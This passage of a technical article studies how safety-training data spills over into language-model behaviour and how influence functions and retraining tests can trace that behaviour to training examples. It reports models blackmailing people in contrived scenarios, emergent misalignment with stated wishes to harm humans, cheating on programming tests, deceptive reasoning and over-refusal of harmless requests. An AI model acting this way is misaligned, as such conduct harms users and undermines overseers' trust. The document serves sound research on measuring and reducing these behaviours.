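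Swapping the responses to the 734 date prompts was enough to remove date confusion from the Gemini mix and to create it in the Olmo mix. Swapping the responses to the 540 role-playing prompts did the same for blackmail. Dropping either group of prompts had almost no effect. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles and the scenario reads like a story with a role for the model.

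Some other evidence suggests that the way a student changes depends on its teacher. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on responses from three teachers. The student's traits moved toward the teacher's with a correlation of 0.90 for one teacher, 0.71 for another, and 0.38 for the third, which was no better than chance.

### Why dropping prompts can hide an effect

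Dropping a prompt removes one lesson, so the model's behavior depends on what it learns from the others. A swap replaces that lesson with a different one. Some made-up numbers show how the two methods can disagree.

Suppose Gemini's responses to the date prompts push the model 30 units toward doubting the date, and Gemini's other responses push it 10 units the same way. Olmo's corresponding responses push it equally far in the opposite direction. The model doubts the date whenever the pushes toward doubt add up to more than the pushes away from it.

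| Training data | From date prompts | From other prompts | Total | Doubts the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | +30 | +10 | +40 | Yes |
| Gemini, date prompts dropped | 0 | +10 | +10 | Yes |
| Gemini, Olmo's responses to date prompts | −30 | +10 | −20 | No |
| All Olmo | −30 | −10 | −40 | No |
| Olmo, date prompts dropped | 0 | −10 | −10 | No |
| Olmo, Gemini's responses to date prompts | +30 | −10 | +20 | Yes |

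Someone who tested only by removing prompts would conclude that the date prompts don't matter, even though they supply three quarters of the push toward date confusion. Real date confusion has no sharp threshold, but the weak push from the remaining data matches the team's explanation that date confusion comes most strongly from the date prompts, while the rest of Gemini's responses are also consistent with it. A similar weak push from the remaining data could explain why attempts to filter broad behaviors out of an OLMo model often failed.

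Swapping also keeps the prompts and the number of examples fixed, so researchers can replace a large part of the data without leaving so few examples that the model overfits.

However, swapping one teacher's refusals for another's would not reveal a side effect that both sets share. A study of safety data therefore needs both methods, or a three-way comparison of terse refusals, thoughtful refusals and no safety prompts.

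### The 89 WildGuardMix prompts

The Google DeepMind team trained a student model on Gemini's responses to the 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and Olmo's responses to the other 9,911 prompts. This student blackmailed more often than one trained entirely on Olmo's responses, though less than 1 percent of the training mix differed. The post shows the size of the increase only in a chart.

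The swap changed who wrote the 89 responses, but it didn't simply add refusals, so it doesn't prove that refusals cause blackmail. The swapped group includes every WildGuardMix prompt in the sample that either model refused. Olmo had probably already refused some of them, and for others the swap may have replaced Olmo's refusal with Gemini's answer. After the swap, the student could have seen more refusals, fewer, or about as many.

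Other traits of Gemini's writing are a better explanation. Almost all the swaps affected blackmail, including those with no particular connection to safety, and the effect was especially strong when the team added a little Gemini data to the Olmo mix. Harmful requests also often use a fictional scene, so some of the 89 responses may teach role-play, which the team already suspects is the cause.

Chance is harder to rule out, because blackmail was the noisier of the two behaviors and the team picked WildGuardMix after an earlier experiment had swapped each of Olmo's component datasets. A dataset chosen for its promising result often shows a smaller effect when someone repeats the experiment.

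Several controls would help separate these explanations:

1. Swap 89 randomly chosen prompts instead, with several seeds. If blackmail rises as much, the safety prompts aren't special.
2. Keep Olmo's decision on each of the 89 prompts but have Gemini write the response. This changes the style while holding the number of refusals fixed.
3. Keep Olmo's style but change the decisions to match Gemini's, which does the opposite.
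4. Use refusals from Kimi and GLM on the same prompts. If the cause is refusing, the teacher shouldn't matter much.

Until someone runs further tests, the result shows that training on a very small set of responses to safety prompts might affect a model's behavior on unrelated inputs. It is weak evidence that training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it more likely to blackmail someone.

### Emergent misalignment

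The clearest evidence that narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated inputs is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad responses begins to misbehave broadly. Marks and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which a model trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

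Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on inaccurate or unsafe answers to health questions, and its conduct outside medicine got worse by about as much as its medical answers did. Its score fell by 0.35 on HealthBench, a test of medical responses, and by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 on three tests with no particular connection to health.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found such spillover consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping training earlier often avoided it. Researchers who look for side effects of safety data should therefore test several checkpoints as well as the final model, since a change in character may appear long after the refusal rate has leveled off.

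These experiments don't show that refusals have a similar effect. The persona explanation predicts no shift toward malice from refusals, because a decent person would decline to help with a burglary, whereas a malicious or careless character would give dangerous medical advice.

Inoculation prompting supports the idea that a training example's effect depends on what the response implies about the character who gives it. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but not when the training prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, because the model is then just following instructions. For training on refusals, timidity, coldness and moralizing are more plausible risks than broad misalignment.

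Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* that weakening a model's refusals in one domain can weaken them in others.

### Beneficial spillover

Good conduct can also spread from one subject to others. In their clearest test, Jagadeesh and colleagues gave two models identical data for 95 percent of their reinforcement learning. For the other 5 percent, one model continued with ordinary data while the other was rewarded for beneficial behavior in health conversations. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on one evaluation.

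Scores also improved in subjects very different from medicine. On programming tasks that a model can't solve honestly, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

The team ran a control with a dataset covering many subjects to find out whether the conversations or the rewards had caused the improvement. The control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas rewarding beneficial behavior had significantly improved results on seven. The prompts alone were evidently not enough, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that responses matter for some traits even when the prompts stay the same.

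Anthropic found a similar effect while trying to stop Claude from blackmailing people in contrived scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

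The team then tried much less similar data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution. Without that step, misconduct rose to 19 percent. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of conduct, so it had learned more than how to pass this one test.

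None of these examples is an ordinary refusal. The most relevant experiment used Anthropic's usual harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, and added descriptions of software tools that Claude never needed. Mixing these versions into training produced a small but significant improvement in the contrived scenarios. The experiment was a response to a problem with Claude 4, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. Its developers wanted that training to affect behavior more broadly, but Kutasov and colleagues concluded that it had failed to carry over to situations where the model uses tools.

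Training on character can also change how safely a model behaves. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that adversarial training on statements about personality made models safer, even though the training included no examples of harmful requests. The instructions in every training example allowed the model to decline a question that conflicted with its values, but the paper argues that this permission doesn't explain the result.

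Training a model toward a trait that sounds good can still have bad side effects. Hunter and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on cooperative responses made all three models they tested more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. It also made the models less agreeable and less caring toward the user, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology.

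## How to estimate the influence of a single safety example

Removing or swapping a group of examples shows only the group's combined effect. To find the individual examples that make a model refuse an arithmetic problem, a developer could retrain the model once for each example, leaving that example out. For Tülu 3's 110,983 safety examples, this would take about 76 years on 32 GPUs. Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, estimate the result of each retraining from the gradients of a single trained model.

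An attribution run has five steps:

1. Choose a behavior and write it as a number f that depends on the model's weights.
2. Compute the gradient of f on a set of test prompts, called queries.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training example.
4. Correct for curvature, which measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change to the weights.
5. Combine the gradients into one score per example, and rank the examples.

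### Writing the behavior as a number

The number f has to change smoothly with the weights, but a refusal rate doesn't. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves every response unchanged, so the rate's gradient is zero until a response flips and the rate jumps. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with accuracy on grammar tests, so they replaced it with a margin, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one.

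Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced refusals of harmful requests with the average log-probability of M = 300 responses:

f(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, xⱼ is a query, yⱼ is a refusal of that query, and Tⱼ is the number of tokens in the refusal. Dividing by Tⱼ keeps long refusals from dominating the average.

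This f would also rise if the model became more likely to write formal English. A safer choice for studying over-refusal is a margin, the log-probability per token of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer to the same query. Changes that make both responses more likely then mostly cancel.

Dai and colleagues also passed their margin through a logistic function, which gives the most weight to queries the model gets wrong or is unsure about. That suits a study of grammar the model handles poorly, but the plain margin is better for unrelated inputs because it weights all queries equally. With the logistic function, a query with a 1 percent chance of refusal would count only a fiftieth as much as one with a 50 percent chance, so a few borderline queries would determine the ranking.

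### Deriving the influence function

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N training examples. Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimize J. Now give z a small amount of extra weight, ε (epsilon), so that the best weights θ(ε) minimize J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

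H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for dθ/dε and multiplying by the gradient of f gives the influence of z on f:

I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and ᵀ turns ∇f into a row so that the product is a single number. If I(z) is positive, giving z more weight raises f. Deleting z means setting ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N. Some papers leave the minus sign out of the definition of I(z) because they score the effect of removing an example, so it is worth checking a paper's convention before acting on its ranking.

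Without H⁻¹, this is the one-step formula with ε as the step size. That formula predicts the effect of a single update, whereas the influence function predicts where the weights would settle if training continued on all the data.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, and f measures how strongly it favors refusing an arithmetic problem. A safety example has the gradient ∇L = (2, 1), the query has the gradient ∇f = (−1, 1), and H is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1.

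Without the curvature correction, the score is

−[(−1)(2) + (1)(1)] = +1

H⁻¹ divides the first part of the training gradient by 4 and the second by 1, which gives (0.5, 1). The corrected score is

−[(−1)(0.5) + (1)(1)] = −0.5

The next table shows the predicted effects of giving the example extra weight of ε = 0.01.

| | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
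| No correction | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| With correction | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.005 |

This example makes refusal slightly less likely, but a developer who ignored curvature would conclude that it contributes to over-refusal. The example's gradient is largest for the first weight, but the curvature of the loss over the whole training set is four times as high for that weight as for the second, which makes the first weight harder to change.

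### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. It also may not have an inverse, because the loss is flat in some directions and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Researchers therefore add a small constant λ (lambda) to every diagonal entry, a step called damping.

The best-known approximation is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It uses the structure of a network's layers. A layer multiplies its inputs, a, by a weight matrix W, and its gradient for one token is δaᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The simpler K-FAC method assumes that the statistics of a and δ are independent, so that the layer's curvature splits into two much smaller matrices:

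H_W ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[δδᵀ]

E is an average over the data, and ⊗ multiplies each entry of A by the whole of S. Inverting A and S separately gives the inverse of the full product. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, A and S have about 34 million entries between them, while the full matrix has about 280 trillion. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, using the squared gradients of individual examples. Both methods ignore interactions between layers.

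Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models in earlier influence studies had 300 million. EK-FAC was about as accurate as a traditional iterative method and much faster, but they still covered only some of each model's layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

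### Storing and comparing gradients

Gradients also take up a lot of space. At two bytes per weight, one gradient of a 7-billion-weight model fills 14 gigabytes, and the gradients of all the Tülu 3 safety examples would fill about 1.6 million gigabytes. Random projection compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. With 10,000 numbers per example, the gradients for the whole safety set take about 2.2 gigabytes. The typical error in the cosine similarity of two gradients is then about 0.01, so the compressed gradients can't reliably rank examples whose similarities to the query differ by less than that.

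A developer who stores the compressed gradients can test a new query without reprocessing the training data. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that keeps gradients on disk in this way. The library includes TrackStar, a method that estimates curvature from the compressed gradients.

Comparing gradients directly, without the curvature, takes the least computation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared this method with TrackStar and K-FAC on small models they had trained with and without particular kinds of text. K-FAC was best at finding the text responsible for each of four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was best for facts. The method without curvature was consistently the weakest.

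Many methods also divide by the size of the gradient, because otherwise a few examples with very large gradients can top every ranking. But in Sindlinger and colleagues' test on facts, 22 percent of the top results were texts with no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the division, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. The division might also push one-line refusals up a ranking of safety examples.

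Grosse and colleagues also tested a shortcut that first discards training text sharing few distinctive words with the query. Using it to study spillover would be a mistake, because it removes the examples whose effects would be most surprising. Their other shortcut, which processes dozens of queries in one pass over the training data, keeps those examples.

### Probes and Concept Influence

Another family of methods compares activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a text. The simplest, often called RepSim, ranks training examples by how similar their activations are to the query's.

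A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, for instance to distinguish refusals from helpful answers. Its weights give a direction v, and a hidden state that points further along v looks more like a refusal to the probe. Kowal and colleagues describe two ways to score training examples with such a direction. Vector Filter measures how far the hidden state a(x, y) of a prompt x and its training response y points along v:

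v · a(x, y)

Projection Difference subtracts the same measurement for the response y′ that the model would have given without the training:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Subtracting the score of the model's own response matters for refusals. Suppose two training refusals both score 5, but the model's own responses to the two prompts score 4.8 and 1. Vector Filter ranks the examples equally, whereas Projection Difference scores them 0.2 and 4. The first example scores lower because the model would have refused that request anyway.

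In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues combined probes with influence functions in a method they call Concept Influence. It keeps the influence formula but defines f as v · a(x), the strength of the concept in the model's hidden state on a query x. The ranking then depends less on the exact words of a particular response. They also show that the two scores that need less compute follow from Concept Influence after three simplifications, which drop the curvature, ignore how the weights connect the query to the training example, and replace the remaining gradient with a difference between hidden states.

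The second simplification is a serious problem for research on spillover. Unlike Concept Influence, Vector Filter and Projection Difference never use the harmless query, so they can identify examples that teach refusal but not those that cause the model to refuse arithmetic. Kowal and colleagues found that the methods that need less compute became less reliable when the training data and the behavior were about different subjects, and they recommend gradient-based methods in such cases. Vector Filter, for example, sometimes failed completely when the training data consisted of flawed arithmetic solutions and the behavior was "evil" conduct.

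A related method, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), fits a simple formula that predicts refusal from features inside the model, then estimates how each training pair would change the formula.

### What a run costs

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 training examples. The last column scales their times to the Tülu 3 safety set, assuming the same hardware and a constant time per example.

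| Method | 1,000 examples | 110,983 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 36 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 36 hours |

These times leave out the inverse Hessian, which takes substantial time and memory for large models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) could not scale EK-FAC to their 8-billion-weight model in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution. Luo and colleagues ran it on a 7-billion-weight model, and used a machine with eight H200 GPUs for their experiments. Jiao and colleagues estimated that choosing fine-tuning data by gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as choosing it at random, and that comparing hidden states took 6 times as much.

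A smaller model can sometimes be used in place of a larger one to estimate which examples have the most influence. Luo and colleagues ranked 64,000 examples separately with the 1-billion and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2. The two lists of the 1,600 highest-scoring examples had 41.5 percent in common, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance. A small model is therefore useful for a first pass, but more than half of its top examples would differ from the larger model's.

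### Pointing the method at spillover

A study of spillover has to start from harmless queries and ask which safety examples make the model more likely to refuse them:

1. Collect harmless queries, in separate near and far sets. The trigger-matched requests that Xue and colleagues made are good near queries, and arithmetic or programming problems can serve as far ones.
2. Write a refusal and a helpful answer for each query, in varied wording. Where the model really does refuse, use its own refusal.
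3. Define f as the average margin between refusal and helpful answer, and score every safety example.
4. Score the same examples on a set of harmful queries.
5. Score a random sample of ordinary training examples, to see how large a score can be without any safety data.

Comparing the scores on harmful and harmless queries sorts the examples by their likely effects:

| Effect on harmful queries | Effect on harmless queries | Interpretation |
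|---|---|---|
| Raises refusal | None beyond the ordinary range | Localized |
| Raises refusal | Raises refusal | Useful, but spills over |
| None beyond the ordinary range | Raises refusal | A good candidate for rewriting or removal |
| Any | Lowers refusal | Counteracts over-refusal |

A margin changes even when the model still answers every question, so a safety example may have a clearly positive score on arithmetic queries without causing any refusals.

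Individual scores are usually tiny in a large safety set. The effect of removing a group of examples is approximately the sum of its members' effects, so developers can add up the scores by source, subject or style of refusal. Kowal and colleagues form such groups automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into features people can often interpret. The sum ignores interactions between examples, which may matter when a group is large.

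### How the choice of queries can mislead

The training examples that rank highest for a single query often just share its words. Grosse and colleagues traced a response in which an AI assistant says it would like to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million weights, the top results included a political news report that contained the same phrase. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top result was a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer talks to the crew of its spaceship. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that, as models get larger, the top results generally shift from sharing words with the query to sharing themes.

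Using a larger model doesn't fully solve the problem. Kowal and colleagues traced a response in which a 7-billion-weight model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", pointed to data about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. If ordinary influence functions were used to trace a refusal of "How can I kill weeds?", they might likewise just turn up every safety example that contains the word "kill".

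Averaging gradients over many queries reduces the effect of each query's particular words. If that effect is independent across queries, averaging 300 gradients shrinks it to about 6 percent of its size and leaves the part they share intact. But the shared part includes any wording the queries have in common. If every refusal in the query set begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't", the ranking may find examples that teach the apology and miss those that teach the decision to refuse. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk for one of their query sets by having another model write the target answers in eight styles.

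Contrasting the influence on two responses also removes some of the influence common to both. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training text by its influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on a matching incorrect sentence. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for two of the four grammatical patterns, but the contrast was essential for the other two.

A query set can also be too broad. Luo and colleagues built their safety set from 300 harmful prompts of many kinds, with no harmless prompts for contrast. When they used it to choose which training responses to replace with refusals, the retrained model's score on XSTest fell from 0.516 to 0.252. They blame the broad query set for the over-refusal. However, the score fell by exactly the same amount when they replaced the same responses with agreement to help, so it may not measure over-refusal alone.

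The prompts in the training data can also be misleading. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and used attribution to find them. In a harder version, the ordinary data included refusals of harmful requests. The table shows scores for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and for the WildGuard classifier, which just reads each example. A perfect score is 1.

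| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| RepSim | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

All three attribution methods often confused refusals with unsafe answers, probably because both follow harmful requests. A method with this flaw could also wrongly link an example to over-refusal because of its prompt, even though its response teaches the model to help. Developers can check for this by scoring the prompt twice, once with a refusal and once with a helpful answer. If the two scores are close, they mostly reflect the prompt.

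A good test of any ranking is to split the queries in half and rank the examples separately with each half. If the two lists have little in common, they reflect the particular queries more than the behavior. Repeating the calculation with the same queries is also useful, because *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when run twice with identical settings.

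### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with ordinary ones, then used attribution methods to trace harmful responses back to the harmful examples. For Llama 2, every method ranked a harmful example first in at least 92 percent of cases when half the data was harmful. With 230 ordinary examples, the three gradient-based methods did so in 0.1, 0.3 and 7.3 percent of cases, while RepSim did so in 97.7 percent.

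A random pick would have been right 8 percent of the time, so two of the methods did far worse than chance. Noise alone wouldn't cause that. A likelier explanation is that a few ordinary examples with very large gradients topped almost every ranking. This fits later results from Jiao and colleagues, in which methods that divide by the size of the gradient were consistently better at finding unsafe data than methods that don't.

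Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first is approximation error. If the damping λ is large compared with the curvature, the inverse of H + λ is close to 1/λ in every direction, and the correction does almost nothing. In the two-weight example, the score is −0.42 with λ = 0.1, zero with λ = 2, and positive with any larger λ, as it would be without the correction. In Li and colleagues' experiments, methods with and without curvature often gave nearly identical results.

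Later work suggests that this is a weakness of particular approximations. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong (2025) found that more accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification task, and Sindlinger and colleagues' results with K-FAC suggest the same for small language models. But the gain can be modest. On Jiao and colleagues' harder test, EK-FAC scored 0.334, compared with 0.302 for a plain dot product of gradients.

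The second objection is that the derivation assumes training has reached a minimum, which fine-tuning rarely does. Researchers have mostly responded by reinterpreting the score. Grosse and colleagues treat it as a local estimate of how the model would change if an example counted slightly more and the weights stayed near their current values. This is mathematically sounder, but the score no longer predicts the effect of retraining from scratch, and they expect it to miss large reorganizations during training. Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and measuring whether the losses on the training example and the query rise and fall together. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, however, both this method and EK-FAC performed poorly and mostly detected shared words.

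Finally, Li and colleagues object that we can learn little about a change in behavior from a change in the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights equally far, by 0.13, yet 0.5 percent of attacks succeeded after the harmless data and 91 percent after the harmful data. This shows that distance is a poor measure of influence, but the influence function also takes direction into account. In the two-weight example, moving the weights by (−0.01, 0.01) raises f by 0.02, while moving them equally far by (0.01, 0.01) leaves it unchanged. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because f is only a proxy for behavior. Raising the log-probability of a few hundred written refusals may not make the model refuse more often.

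RepSim's success is also less relevant to spillover than it looks. Li and colleagues counted a training example as correct if it belonged to the same category as the query, which favors a method that looks for similar texts. They did find that models trained on RepSim's selections performed better on two of three tasks. But studying spillover means finding out whether examples from a different category matter, and similarity search is largely based on the assumption that they don't.

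In a test on facts, Jiao and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of shared words by replacing names in the training evidence with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On a model with 8 billion weights, gradient similarity then recovered 62.6 percent of the relevant examples in its top 50 results, twice as many as keyword search. RepSim did almost as well, at 62.5 percent. No method did best on every task in their benchmark. When they used attribution to choose fine-tuning data for three tests of knowledge and reasoning, gradient similarity did slightly worse than random selection on all three.

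Even a correct ranking may include examples that nobody would recognize as causes. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test on facts, only 19 percent of the top results mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66 percent mentioned just one. A safety example that makes a model refuse arithmetic more often may look equally unremarkable, so a developer can't confirm a ranking just by reading its top examples.

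## How to check an attribution by retraining

If a ranking correctly identifies the training examples responsible for a behavior, a model trained without those examples should no longer show the behavior (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*). To test this, a developer changes the top-ranked examples, retrains, and compares the result with a model retrained after the same change to random examples.

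The comparison with randomly chosen examples matters because almost any change to the data has some effect. Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of harmless requests, and 12 percent after the developer retrains it without the 1,000 top-ranked examples. If retraining without 1,000 random examples lowers the rate to 14 percent, the ranking accounts for only 2 of the 8 points.

### Designing the test

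1. Rank the examples, and decide in advance how many to change and which tests to run.
2. Change the top-ranked examples and retrain from the same starting model, with the same settings and data order.
3. Make the same change to equally many random examples, using several random draws.
4. Compare the models on prompts that played no part in the ranking.

The result also depends on where the random examples come from. If the top-ranked examples are all refusals and the random ones come from the whole mix, a difference may show only that training on refusals makes a model refuse more. Randomly chosen refusals are a stricter control. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, describes a test that uses this kind of control but doesn't require retraining. Researchers made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the literary texts that most influenced its social reasoning. Its score on a social reasoning test fell further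 than when they made it unlearn random literary texts.

The result also depends on how the training data is changed. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that deleting examples and giving them extra weight produced different rankings in a small image classifier, for which they could compute effects accurately. An influence function estimates what happens when an example counts slightly more, so its scores can be accurate and still fail a deletion test. The deletion test is still the most relevant one for a developer who plans to delete data.

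Repetition makes it harder to find the right examples. Yu's team trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC recovered 70 percent of the relevant documents, but with 50 per fact it recovered 45 percent. The share recovered by TRAK, another gradient-based method, fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

One cause is that an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. For a word the model predicts with probability p, the usual loss multiplies the gradient by 1 − p. All else equal, a stock refusal whose words each have a 99 percent probability scores a fiftieth as high as one whose words each have a 50 percent probability, even if the first taught the model more. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

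Deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining may not change the model's behavior, even if the ranking is perfect, when many of the remaining examples have the same effect. This is often true of the refusals in a safety set.

### Filtering behaviors out of OLMo 3

In July 2026, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reported results from this test for seven behaviors of OLMo 3. The researchers started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that includes mathematics, code and instruction following. Repeating the full SFT many times would have cost too much, so they trained LoRA adapters on about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the SFT data.

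They chose behaviors that seemed to become more common after SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every example for each behavior with four kinds of method: EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after training, and a judge model that read each example. They then removed the top 10 percent, or about 2,500 examples, and retrained. In a second round, they removed the top 25 percent. Each time, they compared the retrained model with one trained after removing examples at random.

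For most behaviors, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not stop the model from telling users their feelings were valid. Stripping the bold markers from the training responses also did not reduce the share of the model's answers that contained bold text.

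The probe's only apparent success, on citing ethical frameworks, probably came from a failed training run. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior, which suggests that retraining had not turned it into an assistant. Testing only the target behavior would not have revealed this failure.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced refusals more than removing random examples did. A model trained only on coding problems refused no more than the mid-trained model, but adding the top-ranked refusal examples to its training data brought refusals back. Adding the same number of random examples instead would show how much of this effect came from having ordinary conversations in the data.

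The coding-only model also helps explain why the other behaviors survived. It argued both sides and leaned liberal, even though its training data contained only coding problems. The team suspects that mid-training had already taught the model to imitate assistants with these habits, and that almost any SFT data makes it act like those assistants. Alternatively, every part of the SFT data may teach the habits a little.

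Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, which supports the first explanation. For some behaviors this closed the whole gap, but it did not increase refusals at all, so SFT seems to teach refusal itself. Another test suggested that SFT also teaches the model to validate feelings. Filtering could not remove this behavior, so behaviors learned during SFT aren't always easy to filter out.

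The small training run limits these results. The team's model passed a check for usable answers in an assistant's role 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published OLMo 3. Some differences in behavior may reflect how well each model acts as an assistant. Filtering also worked somewhat better when the team started from a model without mid-training.

### A control with a known cause

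To check that the methods could work, the team created a behavior with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Examples removed | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
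| Top-ranked by activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Top-ranked by the probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Top-ranked by the judge | 163 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked, so their failures on OLMo's broad behaviors are more informative. EK-FAC did not clearly beat random removal, since the 1.8-point difference in rates is about one standard error with up to 800 answers per model. Its failures on the broad behaviors are therefore weak evidence about whether those behaviors have traceable causes.

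The number of bad examples removed doesn't fully determine the result. EK-FAC removed more finance examples than the activation method did, yet left about twice as much misalignment. Variation between training runs could explain this, or the activation method may have found examples that contributed more to the misalignment. Similarly, in one setting Jiao and colleagues tested, removing the 30 examples that a gradient-based method flagged made a model safer than removing the 30 that WildGuard flagged, although WildGuard had been very good at recognizing unsafe examples.

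The control was also much easier than the main experiment. Its bad examples made up half the data and were all about one subject, but a habit like arguing both sides may come from thousands of examples on different subjects.

### Why traceable effects can still be broad

The OLMo 3 result shows that refusal can be traced to specific training examples, but it doesn't show whether those examples also change other behaviors.

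Suppose deleting the top-ranked refusals lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 30 percent. Its refusal rate on arithmetic problems might have been zero all along, or it might have fallen from 20 to 2 percent. A test that scores only harmful requests would give the same result in both cases.

The coding-only model doesn't settle whether safety data spills over into other tasks either. It shows that coding examples don't teach refusal, but not whether refusal examples affect coding. Researchers could test this by comparing arithmetic, coding and conduct in models trained without the top-ranked refusals and models trained without randomly chosen examples. The filtering test already produces these models, so this requires only more evaluation.

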